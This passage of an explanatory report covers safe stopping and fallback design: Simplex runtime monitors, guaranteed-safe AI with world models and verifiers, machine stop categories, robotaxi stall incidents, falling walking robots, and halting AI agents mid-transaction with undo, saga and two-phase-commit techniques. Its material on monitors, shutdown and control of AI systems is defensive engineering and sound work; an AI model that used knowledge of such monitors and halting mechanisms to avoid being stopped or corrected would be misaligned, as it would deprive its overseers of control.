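Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use simulation to avoid having to prove that a backup neural network will always find a way out of danger. Such networks can be good at this, but the proof is hard. In this design, the backup network proposes a complete sequence of commands, and the monitor checks it before the main controller may act. If the sequence fails the check, the system carries out the last one that passed. The backup can therefore make a mistake without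 endangering the system, provided that a safe sequence is always stored.

In one of Mehmood and colleagues' two case studies, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16s. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented collisions, and the paper proves that it does so in general for the aircraft as modelled. The proof does not establish how often the main controller is in use, since it would also hold for a group that flew on stored sequences nearly all the time. A buyer should therefore ask for the share of time under backup control in realistic tests. Hobbs and colleagues suggest also recording the size of each correction and how close the system was to its limit.

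More recent work tries to reduce unnecessary switching. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the quality of the switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe the recoverable set. Its method does part of that work at the design stage and constructs the safe region for the current situation during operation.

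*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception, the stage at which an autonomous system detects its surroundings. In an earlier design, Neural Simplex, the safe controller passed some information to the complex one, which helped avoid needless fallbacks. Synergistic Simplex lets the two sides cooperate more closely. This can reduce false alarms, but the cooperation needs its own check. If the safe side accepts a learned system's false report that the road is clear, an unrecoverable state could look recoverable.

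### Guaranteed-safe AI and its fallback

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper, want to give AI systems in general the kind of guarantee that engineers seek for aircraft. They argue that tests can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. Their proposal has three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain that description is.
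- **Safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that checks the AI or its outputs against the specification and produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can audit.

For the drone, the world model would cover its flight, the terrain and the wind. The specification would define the allowed states, and the verifier would show that the drone stays within them.

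Such a guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest watching for signs during operation that the model is wrong, and disabling the AI if they appear. They recognise that disabling the AI can itself be dangerous, for example when it is controlling a moving car. Such a system should have a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

In the driving example, the backup has a more restricted specification and a world model that makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The weaker assumptions are essential because if the backup relied on the assumption that the monitor had just found to be false, its proof would fail at the handover.

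They also propose approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again, shut down or move to a safe mode. A calculation from the paper helps show the benefit of this limit. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

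### Checking every point at which a plan could be cut off

A limited period ends at a known time, but a monitor can disable the AI at any step. A verifier that approves a plan in advance must therefore check every point where the plan could be cut off, as well as its end. If the plan passes through the states *x*₀, *x*₁ and so on up to *x*ₖ, all of them must belong to the recoverable set *R*. If a step has several possible results, all of those must belong to *R* too. If the switch takes half a second, the backup must be able to recover from the state the system has reached under the old command by then.

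A Simplex monitor covers these points automatically, because before each command it checks that the backup controller could still keep the process safe. A verifier that receives a whole plan covers them only if the specification requires it.

Suppose the drone plans to fly through a valley that is 3 km long and 200 m wide, with a bend after 2 km and a broad basin at the far end. The valley is too narrow for the holding circle. The backup can fly straight ahead and climb at 5 m/s until the drone is above the rim, 150 m higher, where it has room to circle. The drone covers 900 m during the 30-second climb, and the decision delay adds 15 m.

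| Where the plan is cut off | What the backup does | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,085 m into the valley | Climbs above the rim before the bend, then circles | Yes |
| 1,085 to 2,000 m | Reaches the wall at the bend before it is high enough | No |
| 2,000 to 3,000 m, after the bend | Climbs above the rim or reaches the basin, then circles | Yes |

The plan would pass a check of the drone's final position, which is in open air, and a check of the planned path for collisions, since the drone never touches a wall as long as the main controller keeps working. Finding the stretch of about 30 seconds when the backup controller could not get the drone out safely requires checking each point where the main controller could be cut off.

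Flying above the rim removes the gap, and flying higher through the valley shortens it. The drone could also have a backup controller that follows the valley round the bend, so that finishing the flight becomes the safe response. That controller needs accurate navigation, which the original fault may have disabled.

A small computer can easily handle the extra checking in this case. At two checks a second, the flight has 200 cut-off points, and simulating 65 seconds of backup flight from each takes 26,000 steps. Uncertainty makes the task much larger. If each step could turn out in two ways, there would be over a million possible histories after 20 steps. Verifiers then have to follow whole sets of states at once, and those sets must be large enough to include everything that could happen, which makes the checks too cautious again.

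Some worthwhile plans will fail the test because part of the task has no backup. Forbidding all of them would be too strict, but the specification should identify each such part, limit how long it lasts, and require the main controller to be fail-operational throughout. People can then decide whether the task is worth the risk.

### Whether anyone can build the world model

The most serious objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models as a research priority but describes them as still hard to build. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, adds that accurate predictions do not make a model safe to rely on. Errors in the system's observations, memory or evaluation of plans can still lead to dangerous decisions, and later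 updates can preserve those errors.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker where knowledge is poor. An AI that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate prediction is possible. Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

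The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous AI only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. The third is right, and it is useful in practice because a monitor can test an explicit assumption during operation, but writing an assumption down does not make it true. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn models whose errors people can measure. It cites early results for parts of the idea but presents the complete system as a vision for future research.

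A backup needs much less than a complete world model. The drone's backup needs a model of the terrain, the strongest likely wind, the drone's flying characteristics and its fuel, but not of the purpose of the flight. Engineers also know which states are safe for a drone to end in, but this may be unclear for an AI that gives advice or acts in an open setting. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with "harmful" advice, whose effects can depend on countless facts about the person who receives it. The approach is therefore most convincing where a small model is enough and a safe end state is known.

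Dalrymple's programme has become narrower. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan Ammann wrote for the programme in May 2026, explained that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and chose cybersecurity as the first application. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

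The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is accepting proposals until 31 October 2026 and expects to fund a small number of projects. The revised plan includes tools that check during operation whether observations still fit the world model. Those tools could signal when a system should hand over control, but its designers would still have to provide a backup controller and show that it can take over at every step.

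## Stopping road vehicles and robots

A drone's backup controller can keep it circling, but most robots and road vehicles have to come to rest somewhere. For machinery, the starting point is IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, which divides stops into three categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, a support page from a maker of such equipment, separates them by what happens to the power of the actuators, the motors and other devices that move the machine:

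- **Category 0** cuts the power at once, and the machine comes to an uncontrolled stop.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the controller brings the machine to rest, then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop suits the metalworking press, whose brake works without power. Other machines need a closer look at what they are carrying.

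### A robot arm that holds a load

Robot arms normally have spring-applied brakes in their joints, so they can hold a position without power. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to *Glossaries*, a section of a robot manual. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path, and the power goes off after a second or once the arm is still. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for an ABB robot controller, describes a stop much like category 1, in which the motors stop the arm and the power goes off after about a second.

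Suppose a robot arm is moving a 10 kg casting sideways at 2 m/s. If the brakes stop the arm in 0.1 seconds, it travels another 10 cm, and the gripper has to withstand about 220 N from the braking and the casting's weight together. If the motors stop it in 0.5 seconds, it travels 50 cm, but the force is about 106 N. A gripper that can withstand 150 N would therefore throw the casting if the brakes stopped the arm, but not if the motors did.

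A category 1 stop is therefore usually better for a loaded arm, as long as nobody is standing within those 50 cm. But it needs the motors and their controller to work, and these may be the parts that failed, so *Glossaries* lists a fault in the safety-related control system as one reason for a category 0 stop.

Neither category determines what happens to the gripper. An electromagnet drops its load as soon as the current stops, and a category 1 stop that also cuts the gripper's supply only delays the drop by a second. A category 2 stop would keep the magnet on, but wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's glossary entry, rules out category 2 for a shutdown in the event of danger. This rule makes sense because category 2 leaves the motors live, and a further fault could set the arm moving again.

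The solution is to treat the arm and the gripper separately. The stop can remove power from the arm while the gripper keeps its own supply, or the designer can choose a gripper that holds without power, such as one with spring-closed jaws. A suction gripper can hold for a limited time without power. A cup 10 cm across needs a pressure difference of about 12.5 kPa to carry the casting. If a valve seals the cup at a difference of 60 kPa when the pump stops, and leaks then reduce it by 1 kPa a second, the casting falls after about 47 seconds. Someone has to lower or support the load within this coping time.

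| Situation | Stop for the arm | What the gripper needs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone enters the work area, and the controls are healthy | Category 1 | A grip that outlasts the arm's power |
| The motor controller is faulty | Category 0 | The same, with enough force for hard braking |
| The arm pauses between tasks, and nobody is in danger | Category 2 | Its normal supply |

Spring-closed jaws will hold a trapped hand as firmly as they hold a casting, so the gripper also needs a manual release.

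### The minimal risk condition and the emergency-operation interval

A factory arm stays in the same place however it stops, but a car also needs somewhere to stop, with other vehicles moving around it.

The state an automated car reaches at the end of an emergency stop is usually called the minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that defines the levels of driving automation. It means a condition to which a user or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. The manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to this condition is called the minimal risk manoeuvre.

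The definition requires a lower risk but not necessarily an acceptable one. Stolte and colleagues point out that standards writers have disagreed about whether a minimal risk condition is a safe state. A 2021 draft of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without a fault, equated the two. ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, distinguishes between them. Stolte and colleagues conclude that a car could reach its minimal risk condition and still pose more risk than is accepted.

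Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the definition of "minimal risk condition". He is concerned about cars that pause in a live traffic lane while they wait for remote help. If a human driver would not have stopped there, he says, the system arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the system handles its own fallback. The term may also change to "mitigated risk condition". Smith regrets this, but the new name would at least make the condition harder to mistake for a safe one.

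In ISO 26262, emergency operation is what a vehicle does between its first reaction to a fault and its arrival in a safe state, and the emergency-operation interval is how long this lasts. Texas Instruments' *“Fail-safe” systems transition to “fail-operational” systems* (2020) gives the example of electric brakes. In an ordinary car, the driver can still press a pedal with a mechanical link to the brakes, but in an automated car with no driver available, the braking system itself has to keep working after its first failure. Designers can extend emergency operation by using motors with two separately driven windings or by using separate batteries.

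The interval a car needs depends on where it is meant to stop. The table uses assumed figures for a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) that brakes at 3 m/s².

| Option | Time until stopped | What has to keep working | What remains dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 8 seconds, over about 100 m | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in lane | Traffic from behind, for as long as the car is there |
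| Pull over, with 10 seconds to find a gap and change lane | 18 seconds, over about 350 m | Brakes, steering, and sensors to the side and rear | Traffic passing close by, and anyone at the roadside |
| Drive 2 km to a service area at 15 m/s | A little over 2 minutes | Nearly everything, at lower performance | Little, once the car has parked |

Stopping in lane is the easiest option for the damaged car but the hardest for other drivers, who have to avoid it. On a road that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour in each lane, a car that stays there for half an hour obstructs 500 drivers. If the car instead drives on for two minutes to the service area, and its remaining steering or braking channel fails at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, the chance that the channel fails on the way is about four in a million. The service area is therefore probably the best choice when a fault leaves a healthy second channel,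 but a car that can no longer detect its surroundings cannot drive there.

Stolte and colleagues describe a fallback for that case, called Safe Halt, from a German research project. While the main automation is working, it keeps planning an emergency path to a suitable stopping place, with a maximum speed at each point. If it fails, a separate selector switches to Safe Halt, which follows that path. An independent detection system looks for obstacles along the path, and Safe Halt slows or stops the car to avoid them. This resembles the stored command sequence in the black-box version of Simplex, except that Safe Halt can still adjust the car's speed to what is on the road. The selector has to be fail-operational, because the car depends on it to stop under either the main automation or Safe Halt. Stolte and colleagues assume that the stopping place is safe, and say that proving this for a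 given operating area needs further research.

### Cruise: a pull-over that caused harm

Pulling over after a collision can be the worst option. In California in October 2023, an automated car from Cruise, owned by General Motors, struck a pedestrian and then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still caught. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the car dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, or about six metres. *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk's self-driving hype hits real-world traffic* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the collision led to state and federal investigations and the suspension of Cruise's operating permit, and that General Motors eventually shut the robotaxi business down.

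A person was under this car, so its safe state was to be stationary, whatever lane it was in. Pulling over is a sensible default for a car with a fault because it takes the car out of traffic, but a specification that always ranks "roadside" above "in lane" would call for the wrong manoeuvre here.

The pull-over lacked an adequate entry condition. Before a car moves after an impact, something or somebody has to confirm that no one is underneath it or against it. Forward-facing sensors may not cover that space. If they do not, the car has to stay where it is with its hazard lights on until a person has checked, even if this blocks the lane. The same applies to Safe Halt or any other backup, because someone may be under or against the car even when the path ahead is clear.

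Waiting for a person to respond is reasonable when one car has had a collision, but it works much less well when hundreds of cars need a response on the same evening.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that a choice is safe. These requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars stood waiting at junctions.

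Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a City Hall hearing in March 2026. Frances Wang (2026) explains in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that this figure counts stops of two minutes or more. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this probably confuses stops with cars. Waymo told The Voice that just over 800 of its cars entered the blacked-out area between noon and 11 pm, so some must have stalled more than once.

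People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

Each car stopped and requested help because it was unsure, which was defensible for a single car. The mistake was assuming that help would come quickly. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and it declined to tell the supervisors its ratio of assistants to cars on the road.

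A rough model with assumed figures shows how suddenly such a service can fail. Suppose 800 cars are in the affected area and 25 assistants are on duty. Each request takes two minutes, so the team can answer 750 an hour. A waiting car sends no further requests.

| Requests per car, per hour of driving | Cars stopped at any moment | Time until a car can move on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 13 | 2 minutes |
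| 1 | 50 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 425 | 34 minutes |

Doubling the requests from one an hour to two makes the delay more than eight times as long, because the team is already working at its limit. The model also leaves out the effect of robotaxis blocking one another, which Smith noticed in pictures from that Saturday. A stalled car can cause its neighbours to stall, and an assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may free a car that is still blocked by others. Smith speculates that poor handling of the queue made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have.

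Waymo was also slow to stop the service. Its representatives told the hearing that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic. Before Fukushima, the owners of nuclear plants had similarly assumed that power would return soon after a cut. Waymo eventually had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups.

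The company can now tell the whole fleet that a region has lost power, and cars that have this information can cross dark junctions without sending a request. It has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first. In the model, the message to the fleet corresponds to moving up the table, which helps more than hiring a few extra assistants would. But the message doesn't help cars it cannot reach. Smith points out that if the power cut had also taken down the mobile networks, the cars could not have received any remote help.

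Stopping does not help when the road is full, either. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, around a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco among crowds and closed roads. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (SlashGear, 2026) reports that some stood there until their batteries ran out, and that tow trucks had to remove some of the cars. A robotaxi waiting in traffic is in a maintained safe state, and its battery sets the coping time. Once the battery runs out, the car can no longer move aside for an ambulance and has to be towed.

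Remote driving is one possible way to free stuck cars, but remote drivers can also crash. Tesla, whose staff can operate its robotaxis remotely, had reported 17 incidents to the federal regulator by June 2026. In two of them, according to the Los Angeles Times, remote employees crashed the car at low speed.

### Wuhan: a hundred cars stop at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more (Reuters, 2026), and the police blamed a "system failure". Nobody reported injuries, although videos appeared to show that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

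*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang Zhen, 2026) gives the account of a passenger whose car halted on an elevated ring road. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about half an hour a recorded message mentioned a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

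If the car could drive to the side once somebody answered, its wheels, brakes and steering were working while it stood in the lane. The passenger's account covers only one vehicle, but it suggests that the design or a lost connection kept the car there, rather than a mechanical fault. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a breakdown in communication with the central system was more likely than a failure of the driving software, and said that cars in this position should ideally pull over. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that industry analysts suggest a fault in the cloud connection or the software may have triggered a "safe stop". As of July, neither Baidu nor the government had published a cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

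In an undated presentation, Baidu advertises "six-layer minimal risk conditions" for its cars. As with redundant pumps, a buyer should ask what the layers share, and especially which of them work without any connection.

Individually safe states can conflict, as they did in San Francisco and Wuhan and in the chemical units with a shared flare. Several hundred stopped cars can block a city's ambulances, even if each car alone would be only an inconvenience. Pulling over only partly solves this, because 800 cars that each need six metres of kerb would need 4.8 km of free kerb nearby. A fleet operator therefore has to plan the stop for the whole fleet, including which cars park where they are, which carry on to a depot, which routes stay clear for emergency vehicles, and what a car does by itself if no instruction arrives within, say, a minute.

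Crash statistics do not show whether an operator has such a plan. At the hearing, Waymo cited its own figure of 88 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure covers ordinary driving, in which cars rarely all fail at once.

### What the law asks of a robotaxi fleet

Regulators have reacted more to the consequences of these stalls than to the choice of stopping place. A recent California law lets first responders request emergency geofences, which are areas that robotaxis must then avoid, and also covers communication between companies and emergency services. At the hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 30 seconds that the law requires with the 50-minute wait in December. Both rules are useful, but a geofence does not move a car that has already stalled inside it.

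The United States had no federal law on the safety of automated vehicles in May 2026. Gioino described the SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill, as still a draft that month. China suspended new robotaxi permits in April in response to the Wuhan stall and resumed issuing them after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese government is also drafting rules for highly automated driving that cover both the vehicles and their AI technology.

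For now, a city that allows such a fleet has to ask the company for most of the details. The most informative are the longest time a car may stand in a lane open to traffic, how the fleet behaves without a network connection, and how many cars the company's staff can help at once.

### Why a walking robot falls when the power goes off

A stalled car stays upright, but a two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints and moving its feet, so it cannot stay upright if its power is cut.

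A simple model treats the robot as a point mass on a stiff, weightless leg. If it leans by a small angle θ₀ when the power goes off, the lean after *t* seconds is roughly:

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t √(g/h))

Here *g* is 9.81 m/s² and *h* is the height of the mass. The function cosh starts slowly and soon grows exponentially. For a mass 0.9 m above the floor and a starting lean of 1 degree, the results are:

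| Time since power loss | Lean |
|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 1.4° |
| 0.5 seconds | 2.7° |
| 0.75 seconds | 6° |
| 1 second | 14° |
| 1.2 seconds | nearly 30° |

The mass reaches the floor after about 1.6 seconds, at 4.2 m/s. For a 60 kg robot, the impact energy is about 530 joules, the same as dropping the whole robot from waist height. Anyone standing within the robot's length is in danger.

A real robot falls differently from the model. If its joints go limp, its knees fold and it drops more nearly straight down. If brakes lock its joints, it stays standing only if its weight is over its feet at that moment, which it often isn't in the middle of a step. Otherwise it topples like a plank, somewhat more slowly than the model because its mass is spread out.

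A category 0 stop therefore creates the hazard. A category 1 stop is right in principle, but the one second that suits a factory arm is too short. A walking robot has to get a foot in front of its moving body before it can rest. In the same simple model, the foot has to land *v* √(h/g) ahead of the mass, where *v* is the walking speed. This is about 30 cm at 1 m/s and 60 cm at 2 m/s. If there is a hole, a stair edge or a person's foot at that spot, the robot needs another step or two.

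A wind-down for such a robot could have these stages, with assumed times:

1. The robot takes one or two steps and comes to a stand with both feet down, in about one second.
2. It lowers itself until its body rests on the floor, in about three seconds.
3. The controller confirms the posture and cuts the power.

A robot that is lying down or kneeling is in a passive safe state, but it needs active control to stay safe until it gets there. If the robot draws 500 watts, the four seconds it takes to get down use about 0.6 watt-hours, so a very small reserve battery can cover a failure of the main one. It is harder to ensure that the balance sensors, the leg motors and a simple backup controller survive the fault that caused the stop.

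Four seconds is a long time if the robot is gripping someone's arm. As with the loaded gripper, the designer can stop parts of the machine separately, so that the arms lose power or release at once while the legs stay powered until the robot is down. Robots on stairs or carrying loads need different stopping sequences. A robot halfway up a staircase may have to finish the climb before it can kneel, and one carrying a drum of solvent should put it down first.

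### The coming standard for robots that balance

No international safety standard yet covers such machines. According to the proposal from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the ISO standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites.

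ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. The draft covers industrial mobile robots that travel on legs, wheels or by other means, need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". It applies to workplaces that the public cannot freely enter, and excludes household, medical and military robots. A second part will cover how companies install and use the robots. The text was a working draft in June 2025 (ISO, 2025). By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, on which national members were commenting.

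*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, which sits on the working group, gives a three-year schedule starting in July 2025. That points to publication around mid-2028, after a wider round of comments and votes. Novanta does not name a safe state for a walking robot. It describes designing safety systems for machines that can lose their balance as an unsolved challenge, and says the group wants to define the safety outcome and let manufacturers choose how to achieve it.

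This approach is reasonable while designs differ so much, since kneeling would not suit a two-wheeled robot. But it leaves whoever buys or installs the robot to specify much of what a safe stop requires. "Stops safely on command" is too vague to test. A usable requirement would state the final posture, the longest time to reach it, the area in which the robot may fall if the wind-down fails, and what happens to anything it is carrying.

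## An AI agent halted in the middle of a transaction

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a database query or a bank's payment service. A conventional program, the harness, runs the model and carries out its tool calls. Halting the agent usually means that the harness makes no more calls, but this doesn't cancel or reverse calls already made. Unlike a walking robot, which visibly falls within two seconds of losing power, an agent that stops halfway through paying a supplier may leave no obvious sign until the supplier complains or the account runs short.

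Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's state into two parts. One is the agent's context (its instructions, its plan and the tool results so far). The harness can always cut the context back to an earlier point. The other is the state of the world, including bank balances, shared files and messages in other people's inboxes, and the harness can restore only some of it.

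Discarding the context is safe only if there is another record of what the agent did. Suppose an agent has reserved money for a payment and the reservation number appears only in its context. Deleting the context loses the number but leaves the money reserved. The harness therefore has to write every call and its result to a log that survives the halt.

Restoring an earlier context is also risky, because the agent may repeat whatever it did after that point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which restored agents could reissue payments that had already gone through. In the paper's own study of 95 failed runs, restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35, but in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A language model made these judgements, and most of the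 runs were question-answering tasks, so the proportions may be quite different for payments.

### How far an agent can undo its actions

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes:

- **Idempotent:** the action leaves the world unchanged, like reading a file.
- **Reversible:** an exact inverse exists. For example, the agent can delete a file that it created.
- **Compensable:** no exact inverse exists, but a further action leaves things acceptable, like cancelling a ticket for a fee.
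- **Irreversible:** nothing makes up for the action at a reasonable cost. Their examples include a settled financial transaction and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

Programmers usually use "idempotent" more broadly, for any action that has no further effect when repeated. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent in that sense, although it changes the world.

Zhai and colleagues argue that these classes limit how far an agent can change course, however capable its model is. They define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. An agent that can read an invoice, reserve funds, send a payment, mark the invoice as paid and notify the supplier has a ratio of 0.6, because only the payment and the notification lack an exact inverse. The ratio counts every tool equally, so replacing the payment with a second email would not change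 it.

One method for changing an agent's instructions midway goes back to the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. It undoes what it can from that point on, and the agent then makes a new plan. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it did about as well as starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. An operator who halts an agent to correct it may therefore be able to keep much of its work.

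In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of tool call and test one call from each. Three of the calls act on a database and two on Git, a program that records versions of files.

| Class | What recovery requires | Tool call | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Read rows from a database | The data stayed the same |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back a recorded state that no outsider has acted on | Save a version in Git | The usual undo worked, but lost the markers of an unfinished merge |
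| R2, compensable | A further action at a limited, known cost | Create a database table | Deleting the table worked, with a small internal leftover in one variant |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clear the changes prepared for the next Git version | Preparing them again worked for whole files but not for partly prepared ones |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing is sufficient | Change rows in a database | The database's rollback command had no effect, because the change was already final |

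In the R4 case, the researchers could still reverse the change when they had saved the old values first. The class therefore depends on both the tool and the preparations around a call.

Undoing an action can also destroy someone else's work. In all eight cases where a person edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy erased the person's edit. Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. In both experiments the system looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check for the original state would have passed. A safer undo first checks whether anything has changed since the agent acted, and leaves conflicting changes to a person.

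The two schemes classify messages differently. Zhai and colleagues consider an email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended disclosure to outsiders in R4, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. Their rule suits a leaked password, but it seems too strict for a routine payment notice, where a correction normally repairs the harm. Waghmare and Sufi also describe their labels as drafts. One of them reviewed 148 labels with AI assistance, agreed with 75 and changed 67 to a rating that is harder to undo.

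An agent can also check whether an action can be undone before taking it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses five tiers of reversibility and blocks any call for which its program finds no good enough sequence of undo steps. In simulated customer service, this raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business area, and stronger models often did worse. The score does not measure prevented harm, so the blocked calls may still have been worth blocking. But a company has to pay its suppliers even though it cannot simply take the money back. For such tasks, the reversibility tier is more useful for deciding where to put checks and approvals than whether the agent may act at all.

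### What databases do with half-finished work

Moving money between two accounts in one database takes two changes, and a crash between them would make money vanish or appear. The database therefore treats both changes as one transaction and keeps a log, which it uses after a crash to complete both or undo both. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies this all-or-nothing rule to agents. The effects of a task become visible only once its required steps and checks have succeeded; otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for what it can. The paper reports a 10.6% gain over other agents, but on general benchmarks rather than tests of interrupted payments.

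Two-phase commit extends the rule to several databases:

1. A coordinator asks each participant to prepare its change.
2. Each participant checks that it can make the change, saves it to disk, locks the affected records and votes yes. If it cannot, it votes no.
3. If every participant voted yes, the coordinator records a decision to commit and tells them all. Otherwise it tells them to abort.

A participant that has voted yes and then loses contact with the coordinator is in doubt. It cannot commit, because another participant may have voted no, and it cannot abort, because the coordinator may already have told the others to commit. It has to keep its records locked until it receives the decision. If an AI agent were the coordinator, halting it between the vote and the decision could leave every participant's records locked.

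The term "in doubt" also fits any operation whose sender does not know whether it took effect, such as a payment request that received no reply.

Few banks would let a customer's software lock their records while an agent works for an hour. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, add that long transactions can slow a system severely or force many others to roll back. They build instead on the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, and gives each a compensating action C, a new action that offsets its effect. If the work fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

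T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

For example, an agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car would cancel the hotel and then the flight. Because a saga holds no locks between steps, the hotel may already have turned another guest away. The agent may also have to pay a cancellation fee.

Some steps have no acceptable compensating action. A designer can place such a step as late as possible, after every check that might fail, and treat it as the point of no return. If the work stops before that step, the system compensates for what it has done. If it stops afterwards, the system completes the remaining steps, repeating them if necessary, so those steps must be safe to repeat.

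### A supplier payment, step by step

Suppose a company has €30,000 in its account and an agent is paying a supplier's invoice for €12,000. The agent reads the invoice, reserves the funds, sends the payment, marks the invoice as paid and notifies the supplier. For each payment, the harness creates a request key, a unique label that the bank stores with the payment and can look up later. The harness writes the key to its log before it sends the payment request.

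| The halt comes after | State of the world | Response | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the invoice | Nothing has changed | Cancel | The invoice stays unpaid |
| Reserving funds | €12,000 is set aside | Cancel, and release the money | Only €18,000 is available for other bills |
| Sending the payment, with no reply yet | In doubt | Query the bank by request key | The company may pay twice or not at all |
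| Sending the payment, with the bank's confirmation | The supplier has the money, but the invoice still looks unpaid | Finish the record and notify the supplier | Someone else may pay the invoice again |
| Marking the invoice as paid | The books are right, but the supplier has no notice | Finish by notifying the supplier | The supplier may send a reminder |
| Notifying the supplier | The task is complete | Nothing, or compensate if the payment was wrong | Nothing, or the company loses the money |

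Before the agent sends the payment, cancelling the transaction is easy. Once the payment has gone through, finishing the record is easier than getting the money back, and it also prevents a second payment.

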